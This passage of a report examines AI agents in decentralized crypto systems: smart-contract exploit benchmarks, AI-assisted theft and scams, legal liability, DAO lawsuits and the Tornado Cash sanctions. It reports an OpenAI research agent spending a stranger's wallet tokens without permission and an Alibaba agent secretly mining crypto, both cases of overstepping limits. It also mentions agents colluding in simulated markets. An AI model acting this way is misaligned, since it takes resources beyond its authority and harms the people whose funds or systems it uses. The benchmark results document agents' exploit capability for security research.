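To test whether AI agents can steal funds, researchers copy a blockchain as it stood before a real theft and let an agent attack the copy. Nobody loses money, and the researchers can measure what the agent would have taken.

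In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built the SCONE-bench test from 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models, running as agents, each had eight attempts per contract, with an hour per attempt to find a flaw and profit from it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real thefts for *CyberChainBench* and tested agents separately on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. In the exploitation test, they told the agent which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had, so the results measure only how well it exploits a flaw that has already been identified.

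| Test | Result | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench: 405 past thefts, ten models combined | Robbed 207 contracts | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench: 34 thefts later than the models' training data, three models combined | Robbed 19 contracts | $4.6 million |
| SCONE-bench: 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, two models | Found 2 new flaws | $3,694 |
| CyberChainBench: 200 past thefts, GPT-5.5 | On average, took 43.7% of the real thief's profit | $57.4 million |

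The large sums in the first and last rows need care because the thefts come from a public collection, and the models may have read about some of them during training. The second row avoids most of this problem, and its total is far smaller, at $4.6 million. Two flaws account for 92% of that amount. Totals of this kind depend mainly on how much money was in a few contracts. In Huang and colleagues' full collection, one theft of $513 million makes up almost half of the $1.1 billion total.

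The third row is the best guide to what a thief could earn by searching at random. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and brought in an average of $1.30 per contract. This was barely profitable, but it was a single attempt with a 2025 model and only crude filters for choosing targets. Xiao and colleagues also found that the takings from flaws exploited in 2025 had doubled roughly every 1.3 months over the previous year.

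Both new flaws were real. Xiao and colleagues had no way to contact the developer of one contract, and four days after the agent found its flaw, a thief found it independently and took about $1,000. The other contract's developers didn't reply to a warning, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners. So anonymity protected thieves and kept warnings from reaching the people who needed them.

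By June 2026 exploitation attempts cost less relative to their rewards. Huang and colleagues spent an average of $2.39 on each of GPT-5.5's 200 attempts, or about $480 in all. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that its developer can't take back from thieves, took $44.7 million at 37 cents per attempt. More capable models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, have come out since, so the June results probably understate what AI can do now.

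Fixing flaws proved harder than using them to steal. GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% at finding flaws and 23.4% at fixing them in a way that stopped the attack and kept the contract working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but nearly all of its repairs also blocked some legitimate transactions. An earlier test, EVMbench, used 120 flaws from 40 code collections. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), EVMbench's developers concluded that AI struggled most with finding flaws. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues checked each repair against real past transactions.

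Even a perfect repair often can't be applied. In 388 of Huang and colleagues' 541 cases, the contract was not upgradeable, so nobody could replace its code. Decentralization is a large part of the cause. A bank that learns of a flaw can correct its software the same night, but the owner of an unchangeable contract can only warn people to withdraw their money, and the warning also alerts thieves to the flaw.

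### Have thieves started using AI?

Attackers have probably used AI to steal from blockchain projects, but it is hard to prove in any one case. In July 2026 Secret Network, a blockchain focused on privacy, lost $4.7 million from a bridge, which is software that moves tokens between blockchains. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) attributes the theft to attackers using AI tools, mostly because AI has made old code easier to analyze. That is a reason to suspect AI was used, but it is not evidence about this theft.

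Broader counts also suggest that attackers are using AI, which can easily search thousands of old contracts, a tedious task for people. The security firm CertiK recorded 73 incidents in the first half of 2026 in which attackers exploited code that had been in use for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025. CertiK investigator Natalie Newson, quoted in an article carried by LCX, watches for such changes because direct proof of AI use is rare.

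Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* counts 94 thefts through flawed contracts in the first half of 2026, up 49% on a year earlier, but the total loss was about the same, at $713 million. This would be consistent with AI helping thieves reach many small targets, although Beosin sells security services and doesn't identify which thefts involved AI.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackenProof, through which researchers report flaws to crypto projects for rewards, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Many were duplicates or wrong, and HackenProof now uses AI to sort 70% of them without human help. One Solana development team requires researchers to destroy one SOL for each report they want considered for a reward, which discourages spam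 but also costs honest researchers money.

### Scams, illegal content and agents that take what they need

People who have never used crypto can still be victims. A criminal can use an AI model to write convincing messages, imitate a relative's voice or keep up hundreds of conversations, and ask victims to pay in crypto. ForkLog reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain payments, had so far recorded $14 billion in crypto scams for 2025 and expected the total to exceed $17 billion. The average payment by a victim rose from $782 to $2,764. ForkLog lists AI-assisted impersonation among the main methods.

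People run these scams. The best-known example in Garcia (2026), *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, is a criminal network that texts Americans about unpaid road tolls. Crypto makes the money harder to recover, but decentralized AI adds little because a scammer can use any model that will write the text. An AI agent that ran such a scam for itself would be a real change, but the pyramid scheme described by Marino and Juels is still hypothetical.

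Open weights matter more when a company would refuse the request, because someone who wants illegal sexual images or help with malware can download a model that no longer refuses. A compute network can supply the hardware to run it, but a person with a good graphics card doesn't need the network. This harm arises because the developer no longer controls the model, and the blockchain adds little.

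Agents can also harm outsiders by taking resources to finish a task. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model updating a crypto trading app couldn't get the free tokens it needed for a test, so it spent tokens from someone's wallet without permission, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. The tokens were on a test network and had almost no value. Marino and Juels describe an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine crypto, although nobody had told it to. These cases support the claim that agents sometimes seek money or computing power on their own. But companies ran both systems and could stop them, so the cases don't show what would happen if nobody were in charge.

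### Many agents and no operator

Some failures can happen only when there is more than one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides them into miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict, in which their goals clash; and collusion, in which they cooperate against the interests of others.

Suppose a thousand trading agents use the same open-weight model and have borrowed against the same token. The token's price falls by 5%, and most of them decide to sell. Their sales push the price down further, so lending contracts sell the collateral of anyone who has borrowed too much, and the price falls again, even though each agent may have made a sensible decision. A stock exchange can halt trading, and after the "flash crash" of May 2010, American exchanges canceled the most extreme trades. A smart contract stops only if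 its developers gave someone the power to pause it, and completed trades normally stand.

Some of these harms have already occurred. Moonwell's contracts sold sound collateral because one price was wrong, trading bots took the market away from Spore.fun's young agents, and the Grok theft passed from one bot to another. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) describes research in which malicious instructions spread between language models, and agents in simulated markets colluded without being asked to. The paper is mainly about law and gives little detail of the experiments.

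A large crash or a lasting cartel among agents that nobody operates is still a projection. So far, it has been fairly easy to find someone able to intervene. Bankr could stop its bot, and X could have suspended the accounts. The risk would grow if agents traded through contracts without a pause function and communicated through channels that nobody runs. Identifying who should pay for the damage would be a separate legal problem.

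### How the losses compare with ordinary crypto crime

The known losses from agents are tiny beside the rest of crypto crime.

| Type of loss or crime | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All illicit crypto activity that Chainalysis identified | 2025 | $154 billion |
| Crypto scams | 2025 | $14 billion recorded, more than $17 billion expected |
| Crypto thefts | 2025 | More than $3.4 billion |
| Thefts through flawed smart contracts | First half of 2026 | $713 million |
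| Secret Network theft, AI use suspected | July 2026 | $4.7 million |
| Moonwell loss from code that AI helped write | February 2026 | $1.78 million |
| Grok, 14 Bankr wallets, AIxbt and Lobstar Wilde combined | 2025–2026 | About $1.2 million |

Most of the $154 billion in crypto crime is not stolen money. The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* attributes much of the growth in that total to governments evading sanctions. The total is a minimum because tracing firms count only what they can identify, as Thomson Reuters explains. North Korea took roughly $2 billion, about 59% of the $3.4 billion stolen, according to Fortune (2025).

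The four agent cases add up to about 0.03% of the thefts in 2025, counting money that was later returned but not cases that went unreported. This share is a poor measure of how safe agents are, because they handle so little money. Ling and colleagues put genuine x402 purchases over nine months at no more than $20.3 million, and a loss of $1.2 million would be 6% of that. The 6% is only a rough indication, because the periods differ and most of the lost money never went through x402. Still, it suggests that losses could grow quickly if people gave agents more to spend before fixing the faults that emptied these wallets.

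## Laws that need a responsible party, and systems that lack one

Someone who loses money to an AI agent needs a person or company to sue, and a regulator trying to prevent further losses needs someone to give orders to. Laws on AI and finance usually identify the responsible party by its role.

| Law | Whom it addresses | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers of AI | In stages from February 2025; most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
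| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) | Companies that provide crypto services to clients | Fully since December 2024 |
| US money-transmission rules | Businesses that accept other people's money and pass it on | Since long before crypto |

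### Providers and deployers in the EU

The AI Act gives duties to six kinds of "operator", which *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps in detail. The European Commission's official text of *Article 3* defines the two that matter here. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a bank answers customers with a chatbot it bought from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

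Providers and deployers must be people, legal entities, public authorities or some "other body". An AI agent is none of these, so it can't owe duties itself. A DAO might count as an "other body", though the definitions don't mention DAOs.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. The transparency rules cover AI agents that interact with people, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on agents. The Act therefore applies to a free, open-source sales agent that chats with customers.

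Makers of open-source models have a separate exemption. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that it lifts only two duties, writing technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. It doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and the license must let people freely use, change and redistribute the model, so not every downloadable model qualifies. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists a further exemption, in Article 54(6), which frees foreign makers of open-source models from appointing a representative in the EU, whom authorities would otherwise contact.

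When someone changes an existing AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, that person takes on the provider's duties. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, and its main remaining duty is to help the new one. This is fair to the original company, but it moves responsibility from a party that regulators can locate to whoever made the latest change.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, did not change the definitions of provider and deployer, but it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the preamble, a provider that still controls its system, for instance through a website, may have to follow up reports of misuse. The developer of an open-source release is expected to make only the corrections that are reasonable given how it distributed the system.

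### Large developers in California and New York

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, shows how much the law relies on the developer being an ordinary organization. A developer must publish its website and a way to contact it, and must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

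New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhauled version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the overhauled version as close to California's law. One difference is that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Another is that the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could cover a network of strangers who train a model together.

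Such a network would struggle to meet disclosure rules. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file its name, its main address, and first, second and third contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, but the state would have to identify the developer to collect the money.

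This problem is still theoretical. Covenant-72B fell far below the computing threshold, so neither law would apply to it, even though the company that organized the run is publicly known. The laws also count the computing that the developer itself used, so a person who retrains a downloaded model on one graphics card isn't a frontier developer. Both laws list theft by an unsupervised model as a catastrophic risk, but only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so an agent that steals $100,000 would fall far below the threshold.

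These limits are deliberate. California's legislature wrote that models from smaller companies might need further legislation, and the state must review its definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. For now, decentralized developers are too small to be covered by the state laws.

### Intermediaries in financial law

Financial rules mostly apply to intermediaries such as banks. A bank checks who its customers are, reports suspicious payments and can freeze an account, so governments regulate banks instead of everyone who sends money.

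Crypto removes some of these intermediaries, and some rules allow for this. MiCA's preamble excludes services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". In the United States, money-transmission rules cover businesses that move other people's money, so an agent that spends its own money can fall outside them even if its owner is well known and hides nothing.

Regulators are skeptical of projects that only look decentralized. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, said in 2021 guidance that people who keep control or sufficient influence over a decentralized finance service may count as its provider. AI agents also deal with companies the rules cover, such as Circle and the exchanges where people turn crypto into dollars.

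Token issuers may also have duties, depending on the type of token. Wu reports that American regulators divided tokens into five categories in March 2026, but a token can start as a means of payment and later become mainly an investment. Someone then has to notice the change and reclassify the token.

### Hu and Rong's argument

Hu and Rong argue that all such laws depend on what they call normative address, in which an authority communicates a rule to someone who can understand it and act on it. This is true of prevention as well as punishment. A license needs an applicant, and a safety assessment needs a developer to carry it out. A law requiring software to protect privacy by design instructs the people who write the software. Regulators therefore can't solve the problem just by acting earlier.

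Normative address has four preconditions, and Hu and Rong argue that decentralization undermines each of them.

The authority must be able to identify someone answerable for the system. A person can alter a downloaded model and launch an agent under a pseudonym, leaving only a wallet address. But a single withdrawal through an exchange that checks passports can link that wallet to a named person.

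**Detectability.** The authority must be able to tell whether someone is breaking the rules. A TEE makes it much harder to enforce rules about what happens inside a system, such as how it uses personal data. It matters less for fraud, because a victim knows when goods never arrive.

**Jurisdiction.** Some authority must have power over the person responsible. Hu and Rong point out that Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021, and an agent's operator could do the same. But moving doesn't necessarily put anyone beyond the law. Eleven listed mining companies, most of them based in the United States, must file reports with American securities regulators, and Wu used those reports to find the companies' power capacity.

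**Responsiveness** requires that the person can obey and that obeying changes what the system does. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of crypto payments, kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison. This problem is called the incapacitation gap, and it can exist even when everyone knows who is responsible.

The accountability gap arises when no one can identify the responsible party. Hu and Rong distinguish it from the older problem of "many hands". When a bridge collapses, for example, investigators know who the designer, the builder and the inspector are, but find it hard to divide the blame if each made a small mistake. Philosophers have also described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, where the people involved couldn't foresee or control what the machine did. Blame may then fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little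 control. Some human is present in all these situations, but Hu and Rong argue that decentralized AI can remove the human altogether.

This seems to combine two situations that the law treats differently. An agent launched by an unknown person has someone responsible for it, and police and courts have long experience of looking for unknown wrongdoers. An agent with nobody behind it would be new. A person would have to launch the first copy, but Qu and colleagues describe how an agent could come close to this by copying itself and rewriting its methods for so long that no one could trace a harmful act to a human decision.

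### One fraud, five possible defendants

Suppose someone who calls himself Heron downloads Alibaba's Qwen and connects it to a free agent framework. He runs the agent on a server he rents from Bob through Akash. The agent's job is to make money by selling used graphics cards, but it advertises cards that don't exist, and Alice pays it $4,000 in USDC. Heron has also issued a token whose holders vote on what the agent sells and receive part of its income. Carol owns 5% of the tokens.

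The details would depend on the country, but under ordinary American and European rules Alice could consider five defendants.

**The model maker.** Alibaba is the richest defendant but one of the hardest to win against. Alice could allege that it carelessly released a model that would commit fraud, or that the model is a defective product. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a Florida judge let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. But that company ran its own chatbot, whereas Alibaba neither ran this agent nor chose its purpose. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but doesn't compensate people who have only lost money. Alice could report a breach of the AI Act to the authorities,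 but the Act gives her no right to damages.

**The author of the agent software.** Alice's best argument would be that the author knowingly helped with the fraud, for example by writing a feature that invents customer reviews. Publishing a general tool that thousands of people use honestly would not normally be enough. If the author gave the software away as a hobby, the EU directive doesn't apply.

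**The deployer.** Alice has a strong claim against Heron. If he told the agent to deceive buyers, this is ordinary fraud. If the agent invented stock without his knowledge, fraud is harder to prove, but he still took $4,000 for goods he didn't deliver. He couldn't avoid liability by blaming the software, since he chose to sell through it.

Alice lacks only his name. American courts allow claims against an unnamed "John Doe" and can order companies to hand over records, so she could start with the exchange where Heron bought the crypto to pay Bob. She may not need his name to begin, since Hu and Rong mention that courts have allowed claimants to serve legal papers by sending a token to a wallet. In 2022 a New York court allowed this for LCX, a crypto exchange that thieves had robbed, and about $1.3 million of stablecoins in the wallet was frozen.

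But if lawyers and tracing cost $50,000, Alice would be foolish to spend that much to recover $4,000. If the agent cheated 100 buyers out of the same amount, their losses would total $400,000, and a joint claim or a criminal investigation would make sense.

**The host.** Bob received rent but didn't know about the fraud, and if the agent ran in a TEE, he couldn't have looked inside. EU law generally protects hosts until they learn of illegal activity, after which they must act promptly. If Alice wrote to Bob about the fraud, he would have to act. He still couldn't read the agent's memory, but he could turn off the server. This might protect the next buyer, but it wouldn't get Alice's money back. Overclock Labs, which maintains Akash's code, is further removed because it doesn't own the server.

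**The token holders.** In much of the United States, people who run a business together for profit can be a partnership even if they never signed anything. Each partner is then personally liable for the partnership's debts. Because the token carries votes and income, Alice could allege that Carol is a partner in Heron and owes her the full $4,000, not just 5% of it. If the token gave its holders no votes and no income, this argument would probably fail, and Carol might be a victim of Heron too.

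### What happened when claimants sued DAOs

The partnership argument has already succeeded against DAOs, at least in the early stages of lawsuits. The best-known case is *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. The company bZeroX ran software for leveraged crypto trading, which American law allows only on registered exchanges. In 2021 it handed control to a DAO, and one founder told the community that this would leave them unable to comply if regulators asked them to.

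The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO in September 2022. On the same day, bZeroX and its two founders settled for $250,000. The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose but no registered legal form, and defined its members as the token holders who had voted. The agency delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. The judge accepted this method but also wanted the agency to serve an identifiable token holder if it could, so the agency served the founders.

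Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, fining it $643,542 and ordering it to shut down its website. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger had dissented from the case, objecting that making voters liable would discourage people from participating in governance, since a member who voted to improve compliance would be liable while one who ignored the vote would not.

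Private claimants have made similar arguments. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, people who lost money in a theft from the same trading software sued the DAO's members for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in California found it plausible that the DAO was a partnership and that its token holders were partners.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a man who lost money on the token of Lido, a service that stakes customers' ether, claimed that the DAO had illegally sold unregistered securities. Lido's side argued that the DAO wasn't an entity that could be sued. In November 2024 another federal judge in California disagreed, reasoning that people were running Lido and it wasn't merely autonomous software. He let the case continue against the DAO and three large investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the firms helped run it. He dismissed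 a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint said too little about its role.

These rulings don't fully settle the law. The court in Ooki heard no defense from the DAO, and the other two judges decided only that the claims could proceed. The courts also haven't agreed on whether a DAO's members are everyone who can vote, only those who do, or only investors with real influence. For Carol, who owns 5% of a token and may never have voted, the answer could decide whether she owes anything.

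Even so, the cases weaken Hu and Rong's claim that there may be no one to address. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing Blockchain Research Themes and Design Patterns*, argue that decentralization doesn't remove legal authority and only changes where the law can be applied. Two of the five work for Ripple, a crypto payments company, and they make the argument in a few lines. The DAO cases are better evidence for it. Claimants pursued founders, voters and well-known investors, who aren't hard to find in most large DAOs, where a handful of holders usually have most of the votes.

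An agent could still be harder to sue than a DAO. The judge in the Lido case relied on the fact that people were making decisions. If Heron launched his agent, gave nobody a vote and never touched it again, there would be no group of decision-makers to sue, and Alice would have to find Heron.

### Should software developers have protection?

Developers worry about the opposite mistake, that courts will punish whoever is easiest to find. Someone who writes free payment software may be the only publicly named person involved, even if they never hold customers' money and can't see who uses the program. This concern grew in August 2025, when a jury convicted a Tornado Cash developer of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

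Some members of Congress want to settle this with the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, under which developers who can't control other people's funds would not count as money transmitters. The House of Representatives included a version in the CLARITY Act, a broad crypto bill that it passed in July 2025. In January 2026 Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced the protection as a separate bill. The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the protection would make it harder to prosecute people who move criminals' money.

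Both sides have a point. A developer can't check the customers of a program that runs on strangers' computers, but a criminal service could arrange its software so that nobody technically controls the funds. The bill would change very little for Alice. It would protect the author of the agent framework from licensing rules, but Alice wouldn't have relied on those rules anyway, and Heron would still be liable for fraud.

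### How often is there really nobody?

Every well-documented case of decentralized AI has a responsible person. Andy Ayrey ran Truth Terminal, Marvin Tong's team launched Spore.fun, and Bankr's founder promised to repay his customers. Bittensor's foundation hasn't named its three keyholders, but a court could order it to.

This evidence is biased, because researchers and journalists mostly write about projects whose makers are willing to talk. Anonymous operators are more likely to be among the hundreds of thousands of registered agents and small tokens that nobody has studied closely. Xiao and colleagues couldn't contact the developer of one of the two faulty contracts they discovered, so the accountability gap does occur in practice. Wu notes that existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but considers anonymous developers on decentralized infrastructure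 an unresolved case.

Identifying who is responsible doesn't guarantee a remedy, either. Investigators have blamed North Korea for many large crypto thefts, and the victims have little hope of suing it. Qu and colleagues add that the threat of liability may not deter people who act from ideology or malice, since launching an agent is cheap.

Most of the time, though, the obstacle is probably money. Identifying a pseudonymous operator takes lawyers, court orders and blockchain tracing, which are worth paying for only when the loss is large. AI agents could make this problem worse even if they hide their owners no better than existing methods do, because they make small frauds cheap to run. An agent that takes $40 each from 10,000 people makes $400,000, but no single victim has much reason to go to court.

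## What happened when authorities tried to stop systems already running

Authorities sometimes can't switch off a system even when they know who built it. The best evidence on this incapacitation gap comes from Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of crypto payments. In 2022 the US government banned Americans from using it, and police in two countries later arrested two of its developers, but the program kept running on Ethereum. Tornado Cash contains no AI, but AI agents can keep their money on the same blockchain, and they rely on some of the same kinds of companies that turned Tornado Cash's users away.

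### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

Anyone can trace an ordinary payment on Ethereum. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, describes a user named Tyler Almeida who wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him, so he sent it through Tornado Cash. If Alice wants to do the same with one ether, it works like this:

1. Alice's software picks a secret random number and calculates a fingerprint of it.
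2. She sends one ether and the fingerprint to a smart contract called a pool, where other people have left the same amount. Separate pools take deposits of 0.1, 10 and 100 ether.
3. Some days later, her software produces a proof that she knows the secret behind one of the unclaimed fingerprints. The proof doesn't reveal which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and sends one ether to an address Alice has never used before.

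Alice's new address has no ether to pay the network fee, and sending some from her old wallet would reveal that the address is hers. A third party called a relayer can submit the withdrawal for her and keep a small part of it, such as 0.02 ether, to cover the fee and a commission.

A pool's privacy depends on how many people use it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that if 1,000 people have each left one ether in a pool, any withdrawal has a one in a thousand chance of belonging to a particular depositor. If there is only one depositor, everyone knows the money is theirs.

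Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov were among the developers who launched Tornado Cash in 2019. They could change the pools at first, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Holders of a token called TORN now vote in a DAO on optional features, such as the list of relayers. In May 2023 an attacker seized control of the DAO but gained no power over the pools.

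### Sanctions, convictions and a successful appeal

On August 8, 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office, blacklisted Tornado Cash, including its website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. OFAC said that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, and cited its use by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion is roughly the value of all deposits up to then, so it includes lawful users' money. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to such services in 2022 was tied to laundering.

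Dutch police arrested Pertsev the same week. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held the developers responsible for choosing to build a service with no barriers to criminal use. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

Meanwhile, Almeida and five other users sued the Treasury. They lost in August 2023 but won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit in November 2024. The sanctions laws let the government block property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. The Fifth Circuit (2024) reasoned that the pools aren't property, because people can keep others away from what they own and nobody can keep anyone away from the pools. The court also pointed out that the sanctions didn't prevent the North Koreans from collecting their money.

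This reasoning protects only contracts that nobody can change. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so the ruling would probably not apply to them. The judges also left open whether OFAC could sanction Tornado Cash as an organization.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025, citing a review of "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It then argued that the courts had nothing left to decide. The users still wanted a judgment, and in April the trial court declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. Semenov stayed on the blacklist, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

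In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm over the unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on both, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on all charges, arguing that the evidence was insufficient. She heard both sides in April 2026 but didn't reach a decision, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, so the conviction stood and the retrial request was still pending.

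Prosecutors and the defense also disagreed about whether the trial belonged in New York. Prosecutors pointed out that Tornado Cash had used a cloud provider whose bank was in Manhattan. The people who maintained the service around the pools needed such a provider, though the pools themselves did not.

### How far use fell

Two studies measured the effects of the sanctions on Tornado Cash. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) covers a longer period than the first and adds two blockchains on which Tornado Cash also runs.

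| | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Ethereum, January 2020 to December 2023 | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, January 2020 to June 2025 |
| Weekly deposits | Fell 74% on Ethereum, from an average of 1,184 to 307 | Fell more than 90% within a month on all three |
| New depositors | Fell from 297 addresses a week to 70 | Fell more than 90% within a month |
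| Money in the Ethereum pools | Recovered to above its earlier average, except in the 100-ether pool | Fell by more than two-thirds within 18 months |

The studies agree that use dropped sharply and stayed low, and 74% is the safer figure for the size of the drop. Cristodaro and colleagues write that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. That would make more than 500,000 deposits over the 136 weeks from January 2020 to the sanctions, but their table lists only 201,751 up to June 2025. The 3,800 was probably a peak, which would exaggerate the drop.

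Their table also casts doubt on their claim about the money in the pools. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the Ethereum pools in June 2025. The pools held more than 200,000 before the sanctions, so they had lost at least a quarter, which is far less than two-thirds. Cristodaro and colleagues also write that balances were still falling in 2025, so a late recovery can't explain the difference.

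Brownworth and colleagues' figures slightly overstate the recovery because their earlier average includes months when the pools were new and nearly empty. Still, their charts show that the smaller pools had refilled to around their old peaks by late 2023.

When the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, users didn't come back. The abstract of Cristodaro and colleagues' paper mentions a partial recovery, but their weekly counts show none up to June 2025.

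Some of the fall would probably have happened without the sanctions, because crypto prices were already dropping in 2022, and Cristodaro and colleagues had no similar service without sanctions to compare it with. But use fell sharply in the same week on all three blockchains, which a general market decline doesn't explain well. The effect of the sanctions is harder to separate from that of Pertsev's arrest two days later.

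The studies also don't show that money laundering fell, because people may have moved to services that neither study covered. North Korean hackers switched to another mixing service, Sinbad, run by a central operator. They returned to Tornado Cash within months of police seizing Sinbad's website in November 2023, according to the tracing firm Elliptic.

### Who cooperated

Companies between the users and the contracts caused much of the fall. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline. Major wallets blocked access or displayed warnings, and some companies that relay wallets' requests to the blockchain refused those meant for Tornado Cash. Some exchanges also rejected transactions involving the listed addresses. People could still use the contracts directly, but that takes more skill than using a website.

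Use fell nearly as much on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which depend less on American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that wallets use the same compliance software for every blockchain, so a compliance decision made for American users affects all users.

The firms that put transactions on Ethereum's ledger cooperated less consistently. Specialized companies called builders assemble most blocks, and validators choose among them. Brownworth and colleagues found that several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year after the sanctions and stopped only in August 2023, when the trial court ruled for the Treasury. From then until the study's data ended in December, one company, Titan, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the study's 12 large builders still accepted.

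Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, and the dependence on Titan supports this. But Titan built about a tenth of all blocks, and a new block appears every 12 seconds. If Titan were the only company willing to accept Alice's withdrawal, she would wait about two minutes on average. Blocking the withdrawal would require every builder to refuse it, along with every validator that can assemble its own blocks.

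Blocks containing these transactions paid lower fees on average, so the builders who accepted them weren't doing it for the money. Brownworth and colleagues attribute their choice to principle, but allow that some builders believed they were acting legally. The change after the court ruling fits a belief in legality better.

### Why "unstoppable" doesn't mean "unaffected"

The pools still work exactly as they did in 2020, but they are less useful because each user who leaves makes the service a little worse for everyone else. Assuming deposits are spread evenly across the four pools, new deposits fell from about 300 to about 77 per pool each week. Someone trying to match deposits with withdrawals made soon afterward therefore has far fewer candidates to check. Large depositors have the most to lose from this, and the 100-ether pool was the slowest to recover.

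Courts could close the file-sharing service Napster because the company kept the index of files, but later networks such as Gnutella had no central index. In 2010 a court ordered LimeWire, the company behind the most popular Gnutella program, to disable its software, and the network survived because other programs could still connect to it. BitTorrent survived the closure of many sites that listed its files. Courts could remove a convenient way to get files, which put off casual users, but they couldn't remove the files from everyone's computers. People sharing files were donating disk space and bandwidth they already had, whereas an AI agent has to pay for its computing.

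### What an AI agent still depends on

An AI agent has more chokepoints than Tornado Cash did because it needs a machine, a model and an income. Companies have already used most of these chokepoints, though usually against targets other than AI agents.

| What the agent needs | Who could act | A documented case | Cost to innocent people |
|---|---|---|---|
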